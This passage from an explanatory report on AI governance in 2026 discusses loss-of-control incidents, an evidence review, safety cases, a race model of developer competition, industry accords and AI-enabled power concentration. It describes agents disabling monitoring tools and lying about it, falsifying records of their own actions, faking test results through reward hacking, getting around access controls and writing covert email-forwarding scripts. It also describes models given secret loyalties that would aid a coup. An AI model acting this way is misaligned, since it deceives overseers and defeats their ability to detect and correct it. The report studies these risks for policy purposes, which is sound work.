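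AISI warns against reading too much into the numbers. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and they can't yet say how much the agents' behaviour depended on their treating the exercise as fictional. The figure of ten runs in 122 therefore can't be used as a failure rate for products on sale.

OpenAI reported smaller incidents in the autumn. tv3.lt's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*, a Lithuanian news report, describes two October cases in which agents working on internal programming tasks disabled tools for monitoring AI behaviour. One of the agents then told a programmer that it had not. In November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

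Whether the email case was a loss of control depends on the definition. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) sets three conditions: an agent takes an action its operator has not authorised, this changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. The unused scripts fail the second condition. An auditor can apply this definition without guessing what a model was "trying" to do, but a company that counted only such cases would ignore its near misses. The definition also requires a clear boundary around which actions are authorised. AISI had not thought it necessary to tell its agents to avoid deceiving people online, so it is debatable which actions it had authorised.

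Every incident described here was at most a deviation. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June that nobody had confirmed a real-world case of loss of control, and someone who uses that term only for bounded and strict losses could still say so in December. But Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, called the July attack a "major warning shot" in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence. The attack's importance depends on what we can learn from it about larger losses of control.

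### The argument by premise

Philosophers and AI researchers have set out the argument in several ways. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, summarise a version by Leonard Dung. He argues that AI capable of disempowering humanity is feasible by 2100, that competing actors will build it, that some of it will be misaligned because alignment is so difficult, and that misaligned AI will try to disempower people because power helps with almost any goal. A government deciding what to do needs to establish something slightly different. It only needs a serious risk, rather than a prediction, but it also needs a reason to think that overseers might fail and that policy could help. The argument then has five premises:

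1. People will build highly capable AI systems that act autonomously.
2. Some of these systems will pursue ends that nobody intended.
3. Overseers may not notice or correct this in time.
4. The result may be irreversible.
5. Governance can make this less likely.

There is good evidence that people will build autonomous systems, because they already do. OpenAI runs thousands of agents. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to bring such systems into defence and government. Naam's finding that agents are reliable only on short tasks and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption are reasons to expect this to take longer, but they give little reason to think it will never happen. The premise also doesn't require superintelligence. Russell's definition of the problem refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from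 superhuman at most things.

The claim about unintended ends has a theoretical basis called instrumental convergence. Avoiding shutdown, gaining resources and being free from interference help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may all seek them. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Turner and others that, for most reward functions, an agent's best strategy is to seek power by keeping its options open. The proof applies to ideal strategies, but real training produces imperfect ones, and developers don't pick reward functions at random.

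The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Pursuing an assigned goal by unintended means is different from pursuing an unintended goal. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the former "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have approved. AISI's account fits that description well, since its agents were trying to complete the exercise. In the July attack, the goal was also unintended. Many agents were after a passing score instead of a real solution, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

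Even so, a passing score is a narrow aim that ends with the test. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the automatic scorer. In none of these incidents did a system show a lasting aim of its own, let alone one of disempowering humanity. The premise is therefore well supported for harmful shortcuts but poorly supported for lasting hostile goals. Shortcuts alone can cause a bounded loss of control if a system has access to something important. A strict loss would probably require something more persistent, or very many systems taking shortcuts at once.

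Developers and evaluators have sometimes taken days to notice signs of misbehaviour by AI agents. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and staff noticed only on the last day. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Records of what agents do can also be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that companies tightened containment after the summer but that their ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

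OpenAI claims that the safeguards it uses for products on sale would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. METR and Redwood did not assess those safeguards, so their investigation does not independently support the claim. Outside the companies, the software maintainer spotted the malicious code, and a member of the public opened a suspicious file only in a secure environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Oversight failed where safeguards were weakest, inside organisations that were testing models before release, which is also where the most capable models are.

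The claim that a loss of control may be irreversible has the least direct evidence, because only the catastrophe itself could test it conclusively. People have contained every incident so far. A sceptic can reasonably expect this to continue, and can add Mueller's point that intelligence alone does not bring power over the physical world. But containment was easy for AISI partly because no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack its systems. A system would be harder to remove if it resisted correction, if it had many copies, or if a country depended on it. Stix and colleagues add that loss of control can develop gradually, and people may be unable to say when it happened until the damage appears.

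The most encouraging result for governance comes from an experiment in *The Missing Boundary*. Its 1,800 test runs varied how much pressure agents were under to reach a goal, how far their constraints had weakened, and whether they had an opportunity to do something unsafe. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), agents overstepped only when weakened constraints coincided with an opportunity, and they stopped once the experimenters restored the constraints. This supports the advice of Stix and colleagues to work on what surrounds a system: where people deploy it, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. Policymakers can act on all of these without understanding a model's goals.

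However, the experiment assumes that a restored constraint holds, and in July agents got around the controls OpenAI had set up. Stix and colleagues also think the danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment, because pure malfunctions would still occur. A strict loss of control that began in one country would affect all the others, so rules that bind only some developers leave some of the risk.

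A simple calculation shows how the premises combine. Suppose someone is certain that people will build autonomous systems and sees a 50% chance that some will pursue dangerous unintended ends. If some do, she sees a 30% chance that overseers fail, and if overseers fail, a 10% chance that the result is irreversible. Multiplying these gives a 1.5% chance of an irreversible result. A policy that halved the chance of failed oversight would reduce this to 0.75%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that someone can doubt most of the premises and still be left with a risk worth reducing.

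### The evidence review of October 2026

In a review published in October 2026, Uuk and colleagues tried to judge the quality of the experimental evidence systematically. They identified eight properties that writers on the subject consider important for loss of control, and selected 19 studies. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all.

Three authors rated each assessment separately and settled differences by majority vote. They judged whether the study really measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment, answering each question with "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, the evidence was rated "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on the direction of the result, if most answers were "proceed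 with caution", and "highly" plausible or implausible if most were "reasonable". The team then combined the studies of each property and checked how the result would change with stricter or more generous raters.

| Property | Assessments | Rating | Range with stricter or more generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and pursuing goals independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
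| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: an unintended goal that looks right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how developers score a system | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
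| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the evidence and is not a probability. Many experiments put models in artificial situations, such as a crisis in which harmful action was the only way to reach a goal, so the models might have been playing a role. The review also cites Summerfield and others, who warn that research on AI scheming could repeat the mistakes of the 1970s, when scientists read too much into apes' use of language.

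The selection of studies probably favoured alarming results, because it prioritised influential work and null results attract less attention. All three raters are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the declaration calling for a ban on superintelligence. Both factors would be expected to raise the ratings, which makes the modest verdict more credible.

The review's main limitation is its age. It covers studies found up to August 2025 and systems available up to the middle of that year, so its ratings don't account for the incidents of 2026, which would probably change some of them. The review left open whether models would exploit scoring flaws without an experimenter arranging the conditions for it, and in July 2026 hundreds of agents tried to do so in a company's routine testing. The agents also reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score them, which makes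 the low rating for situational awareness look out of date, although some of their beliefs about the scorer were wrong. However, some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive for self-preservation.

Uuk and colleagues ask policymakers to treat their findings as a baseline for monitoring, not a ceiling on the risk. More capable systems may behave differently, and researchers cannot responsibly test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions, for example by letting a model try to spread across the internet. Evidence for these properties may therefore stay weak however dangerous they become, and a government that waits for a rating of "highly plausible" might get it only after a disaster. The review also leaves out passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over too much control to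 AI.

### What meeting the objective would look like

If the objective were met, identifiable people could change the goals of every powerful AI system. They would learn quickly when a system overstepped its limits, from records it could not alter. They could stop it without its cooperation and without unacceptable losses. Most importantly, they could notice a problem and stop it before the harm became irreversible.

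AISI's incident shows that effort should go into better monitoring more than a faster off-switch. Its agents began to misbehave about three days before anyone noticed, and staff then stopped them within an hour, so better monitoring could have saved days and a faster off-switch only minutes. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

The value of partly meeting this objective depends on the degree of loss. If nine developers in ten keep their systems under control, they prevent most deviations and bounded losses, assuming that all ten run similar systems. But the tenth could still cause a strict loss, which takes only one failure. A government might therefore forbid serious risks of strict loss, but aim to reduce deviations only where the burden is reasonable. Punishing every deviation could backfire by giving companies a reason to hide near misses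 that others could learn from.

Success would also have to last. Stix and colleagues do not expect the danger ever to disappear, and describe the task as holding it in "perennial suspension". If the chance of a strict loss were 1% a year, the total risk over 50 years would be about 39%. Cutting the yearly chance to 0.1% would reduce the total to about 5%, but only if governments and companies kept it that low for all 50 years.

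## Keeping development safe

Keeping development safe means holding developers to a standard in how they build, test and guard AI. It differs from preventing loss of control, which is about an outcome. A company that skips its tests and keeps its model on a badly protected server has not developed the model safely, even if nothing goes wrong. A careful company can also lose control of a system through a fault that nobody could have foreseen.

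The standard also covers harms in which the AI does just what its user wants. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, explains that someone who wants a chemical weapon can already try to hire chemists, but that this takes money and chemists willing to commit an obvious crime. A capable and obedient model removes both obstacles. Developers can partly restore them by training models to refuse, watching for suspicious requests and limiting who can use the most dangerous abilities.

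All of this depends on the developer keeping hold of the model. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing. Protection against theft is therefore part of safe development, even though theft itself doesn't make the model less obedient. Some developers publish their weights, which lets outsiders study and improve the model but also lets them remove its safeguards. Aguirre would restrict the release of powerful models for this reason, much as governments restrict the details of nuclear technology.

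AI systems can also cause harm by accident. A hospital's AI might misread one scan in fifty because its developer never tested it on the hospital's type of scanner. Patients may die as a result, even though nobody meant any harm and the doctors can switch the system off whenever they like.

### How much risk is tolerable

Nearly everyone favours safe AI, partly because "safe" has no definite meaning until someone says how much risk is tolerable.

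Some industries have done this with numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. The United States has a little over 90 reactors, so if each only just met the benchmark, there would be about one such accident a century on average. It might not hurt anyone outside the plant, because a containment building is meant to hold in the radioactive material.

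Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect any failure that would bring down an airliner to happen no more than about once per billion flight hours. They based this limit on the accident record. Airliners used to have roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate among them.

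AI companies mostly use a different type of threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026 and gave the public a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

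These thresholds determine when a company must take precautions, but they do not limit how often the precautions may fail. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

There is a good excuse for not putting a number on acceptable risk. AI has no long accident record to calculate one from, and a made-up probability could suggest false precision. But a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it writes that level down. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether they would have accepted it too.

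Risk limits from other industries wouldn't work for AI, because the tolerable probability of an accident has to fall as the possible harm grows. A limit of one in 10,000 per year, which seems strict for a nuclear reactor, would be very lax for human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, it would allow an expected loss of 800,000 lives a year, around two-thirds of the number who die on the world's roads, without counting the people who would never be born.

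### What a safety case is

Aguirre thinks a guarantee should consist of a number and a reason to believe it. In other industries, the reason is often a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument, and a regulator or other reviewer looks for flaws in it.

A company might claim that its coding agents have less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a major disaster while working inside the company. It could support this with three narrower claims: that the agents can't reach systems outside their own, that software would detect them if they tried, and that staff could stop them in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of a team's attempt to break out of the agents' systems. If the agents later reach an outside system, it will be clear that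 the first claim was wrong.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The inability argument is the simplest, but it gets harder to make as models improve. A developer then has to rely on controls or on the model's good behaviour, and both are harder to demonstrate.

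Testing alone can't show that the chance of a disaster is very small. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 years of operation without a disaster. Engineers get around this by testing parts separately and combining the results. If three safeguards each miss one attack in 100, and they fail independently, all three miss only one in a million. But if the same trick defeats all of them, they together miss one in 100. Independence is hard to establish for AI, especially when one model checks the work of another with similar training. Test results are also less reliable when models reason about how testers will score them, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

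Aguirre's solution is formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program has some property, for example that a person can shut it down. Programmers can do this now for short programs and simple properties, and he hopes AI will help extend it to much larger programs. He admits this is very ambitious. A proof also applies only to the cases its assumptions cover.

A safety case can also become a box-ticking exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. In an official review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company that has already spent billions on a model would have an even stronger motive to assume the model is safe, so the method depends heavily on reviewers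 with the power to reject a safety case.

### Why developers fall short of standards they endorse

Even if every developer agreed on a number, competition could stop them from meeting it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this with a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ.
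- µ is the highest possible capability. The larger it is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- s is how careful a team is, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

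In one example, two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at s = 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, because its AI works 80% of the time, and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 less likely to work, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams keep cutting precautions until the gain and loss are equal, at s = 0.5.

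In general, the teams settle at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Here the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of those cases, so its chance of success is 25%. If both took full precautions, each would have a 50% chance. Both teams would therefore be sincere in endorsing a strict standard, but each would still break the standard if it couldn't rely on the other to keep it.

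The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes development safer, and in these examples so does having fewer teams. Surprisingly, development is safest when the teams' capabilities are unknown. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it can only be as careful as its lead allows. If it leads by 0.3, its rival can overtake it by being 0.3 less careful. With enmity e = 1, the rival will do this whenever it would still have any chance of success, so the leader can't raise its safety level s above 0.3. With e = 0.5, losing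 is less bad for the rival, and the leader can go up to 0.6.

It doesn't follow that AI companies should keep their capabilities secret. They already know a good deal about their own, so the realistic comparison is between the last two rows, where publication either makes no difference or reduces the risk. In other cases it can increase the risk. For example, with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, publication raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. The model also covers only information about capabilities. Information about precautions could help rivals check that others are keeping an agreement.

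The paper lists some of its simplifying assumptions: all teams feel the same enmity, everyone knows how safe a given level of precaution is, and the teams go straight to the final result instead of reacting to events. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenters suggested adding a government regulator. They also said that safer AI might work better, in which case precautions would not always slow a team down.

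Suppose that in the first example a regulator fines teams in proportion to the precautions they leave out, and that the fine for leaving out all of them is half the value of winning with an AI that works. Neither team then gains by leaving any out, so both take every precaution. This assumes that the regulator can measure precautions accurately and has authority over both teams, neither of which is currently true for AI.

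The model also has only one finish line and one possible disaster. Real companies release a new AI model every few months, and small accidents can make them more careful before a large one happens.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic's behaviour in February fits the model well. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the model too, a team's lead determines how careful it can be. Anthropic's position is defensible if a pause would let a less careful company take the lead. But if every company reasons this way, none of them will pause when the race is closest, which is when the model predicts the least caution.

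Yet several companies did hold back after the summer's incidents. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported.

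The simple race model doesn't predict this. One likely reason is that the incidents also harmed the companies responsible, since OpenAI's agents had broken into part of its own infrastructure. A company has a selfish reason to prevent harm to itself, whatever its rivals are doing, but less reason to prevent harms that fall mainly on other people. The pauses were also short, and the companies decided when to end them. By November, outside testers were already using GPT-6.2 Astra.

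### Halt, slow down or press ahead

Most people in this debate accept that developers should test their models and guard them against theft. They disagree much more about how fast development should go.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would stop development earlier, before systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because he thinks people could not understand, predict or control such systems. He would still allow what he calls "Tool AI", which has at most two of these properties at a high level or is weak enough for people to control. One example is a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

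Aguirre's best argument is that humanity can still build AGI later, once someone has shown how to do it safely, but may not get a second attempt if it rushes and gets this wrong. Waiting would delay some cures, but he thinks that scientists with good tools could achieve most of the benefits expected from AGI.

He proposes that governments track the computing power developers use, cap it, make developers of the most dangerous systems liable for harm even if they were not negligent, and require stronger guarantees for riskier systems. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, applies similar ideas between states. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and prohibits some research. Some elected politicians support the idea. AI Governance Tracker's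 *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists Canadian members of parliament who want their government to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban.

Critics reply that a halt would restrain only those who obey it. Aguirre answers that inspectors would know where to look, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, and that a country gains nothing by getting superintelligence first if nobody can control it. The first answer is good for now, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so the models allowed under a fixed cap would become more dangerous each year. MIRI's draft restricts research partly for this reason, but research is much harder to inspect than data centres. The second answer works only for people who already believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that thinks it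 has a fair chance of controlling superintelligence will still want to be first.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes AI as moving far faster than political institutions. In four years, models went from barely writing a working line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A slower pace would give regulators and safety researchers time to catch up without requiring anyone to define superintelligence or give it up.

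In the race model, both teams do better if they can agree to be careful, which supports this proposal. But companies that agree to slow down together can look like a cartel, and their rules may keep out newcomers. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned companies against using safety to lobby for regulations that protect them with a "moat". Supporters of a slower pace can answer that governments should set the limits, and that limits on only the most advanced models would mostly burden the leading companies. That is a fair reply, but no such system exists yet. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to take only one step, which would let outsiders see more of what the companies do but wouldn't oblige anyone to slow down.

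The US government prefers to press ahead. President Trump has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of "tremendous self-policing", and Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued in 2025 that developers make AI safe by working in the open, where others can examine it.

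One argument for this view is that engineers find many faults only when people use a system for real work, so a long delay could leave them with untested theories instead of experience. Companies can also hold back a faulty model without stopping other companies' models. Existing laws against fraud and negligence already apply to AI companies, and Ferguson has opened an investigation into several of them.

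This approach is weakest where a company would bear only a small part of the damage. Zuckerberg's example shows that a company will sometimes delay a model, but not that it will do so when delaying would mean losing the market. Lawsuits can partly correct this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. However, a company cannot pay more than it owns, and learning from experience helps little against a disaster that can only happen once.

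The three positions also respond to different risks, so someone could consistently want to press ahead with medical tools, slow down the training of autonomous agents, and ban systems that rewrite themselves without supervision. The choice among them depends largely on how likely an irreversible disaster is and whether a few more years would make it less likely. People who support a slower pace need to say what developers and governments would do with the extra time.

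### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, xAI.

The accord has four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and use, particularly for hacking and for biological and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, and an outside auditor also checks it. A committee of the company's board then reviews the audits and makes sure problems get fixed. Companies check their financial accounts in a similar way. The accord could have helped in the summer, when agents misbehaved for days before anyone noticed.

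No formal mechanism enforces the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. However, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same date.

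The deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has done what it promised, but they don't settle what the auditor should look for. An accountant checks a company's books against rules the company didn't write. These auditors, however, will start work a month before the minimum standards are due, and the White House describes those standards as internal. If each company writes its own, a good audit could show that it follows its rules even if they allow far too much risk.

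The other agreement came from France, where President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 participants on 9 November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the resulting declaration, which covers misuse and loss of control and specifically mentions cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, share warnings about serious incidents, and give whistleblowers a confidential way to report concerns.

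Published lists of who signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new signatures, which may explain some of the additions, but probably not Japan. Elbalad News' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report, quotes the Japanese government's chief spokesman as saying that Japan had decided not to sign, because it was too early to favour a particular approach.

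The absences from the declaration matter more. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody has explained how the commitments will work without them. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow up on it. In the race model, he would be right about any team that expects its rivals to cheat. A voluntary agreement can still help a little if it builds trust or gives governments a text to turn into law.

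Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. It commits its signatories to "rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. Those standards could be demanding in a country with a strict regulator, but other countries may have none. Developers also agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse.

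Its firmest commitment is that developers will have mechanisms to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, where the worst incidents of 2026 began. However, the commitment covers only operations "within their control", so it excludes stolen models and models whose weights the developer has published.

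## Avoiding concentration of power

Avoiding concentration of power means preventing a few people from using AI to dominate everyone else, which could happen even if an AI system passes every safety test and obeys its operators perfectly.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. Power in this sense is already very unequal. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the three richest men are together worth around $1 trillion, while over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day.

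This objective allows unequal power as long as other people can still check or remove whoever holds it. A billionaire can buy newspapers and fund politicians, but a parliament can tax her and a court can convict her. A company that dominates its market can overcharge its customers, but regulators can break it up. A prime minister with a large majority can pass almost any law, but she has to face the voters again. All three may be objectionable on other grounds, such as fairness, but they violate this objective only if these checks stop working.

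*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists some checks on state power. People can restrain a state by voting, protesting and refusing to convict when they serve on juries. Companies can restrain it through lobbying, donations and ownership of infrastructure it depends on. But companies can also use the same power to escape checks on themselves. For example, a cloud provider might refuse to host an illegal surveillance system, or it might threaten to cut off a ministry that wants to tax it.

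Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only when AI lets a small group severely disempower a majority of people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. If the president of a country of ten million used AI to make himself impossible to remove, that would fail the objective of avoiding concentration of power, but it would not count as extreme.

People usually fear unchecked power because of what rulers have done with it. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. 80,000 Hours accepts that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to repress anyone, and that AI might make their subjects rich. But the subjects would depend on the rulers' continuing goodwill, and many people would object to having no say even if that goodwill lasted.

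*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration of power is not enough to show that a catastrophe would follow. Someone who predicts one also has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Writers on AI have described four main routes to unchecked power, and a different check on power fails in each.

### Seizing a state

A coup needs accomplices. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and legislators got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes, and those people can refuse.

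Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for human accomplices in a coup. For this to happen, armed forces would have to rely on AI systems that can fight, guard buildings and watch people without human help. Someone would then have to gain control of enough of these systems, which would follow orders that soldiers might refuse. The remaining human forces would also have to be unable or unwilling to intervene. This last condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out.

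A plotter could gain control in several ways. A head of state could have military systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. People inside an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served them when it mattered. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to systems that the army bought years later. A foreign government with a large lead in hacking could take over the systems from outside. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about exclusive access, in which a small group has a much better model than anyone else and uses it to plan a coup.

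Mature democracies almost never have coups, and no army yet relies on AI to this degree. Unreliable AI would also be risky for plotters to use. OpenAI's agents got around their own developer's controls in July 2026, and a plotter's AI might likewise reveal the plan. Plotters will face less of this risk if researchers learn to make AI more obedient. A coup would also give them control of only one state, so other states could still oppose them.

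### A project that outgrows its rivals

Rivals also limit the power of states and companies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author calls a work in progress, explains how the first project to build AGI might escape this limit and become the de facto world government.

The argument assumes that developers can make AGI do what they intend. The project must then decide whose instructions the AGI follows when its written rules are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. The AGI then speeds up AI research so much that it soon produces superintelligence. With superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could still choose to share its power, but nobody could force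 it to.

Even a short lead in developing AGI could be enough to concentrate power. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its rival when AGI makes its research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have done the equivalent of five years' research at the old pace. This assumes that the speed-up lasts for the full six months and that the rival can't steal or copy the leader's work.

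Forethought says that whether an AGI project can concentrate power depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it stays fast, how much the project needs outsiders, and who runs it. A private company is the least likely to succeed, because its own government can monitor it and take it over by force. A government would have no authority above it, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, unless it gave them access to the model.

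METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on some tasks about twice as fast as before. That is far short of a tenfold speed-up, and the economists Imas and Garicano dispute AI's role even in that increase. Forethought itself says that progress might hit bottlenecks and competitors might soon catch up. The case for taking this route seriously is that other states might have only months to react, which is less time than they usually need to negotiate an agreement.

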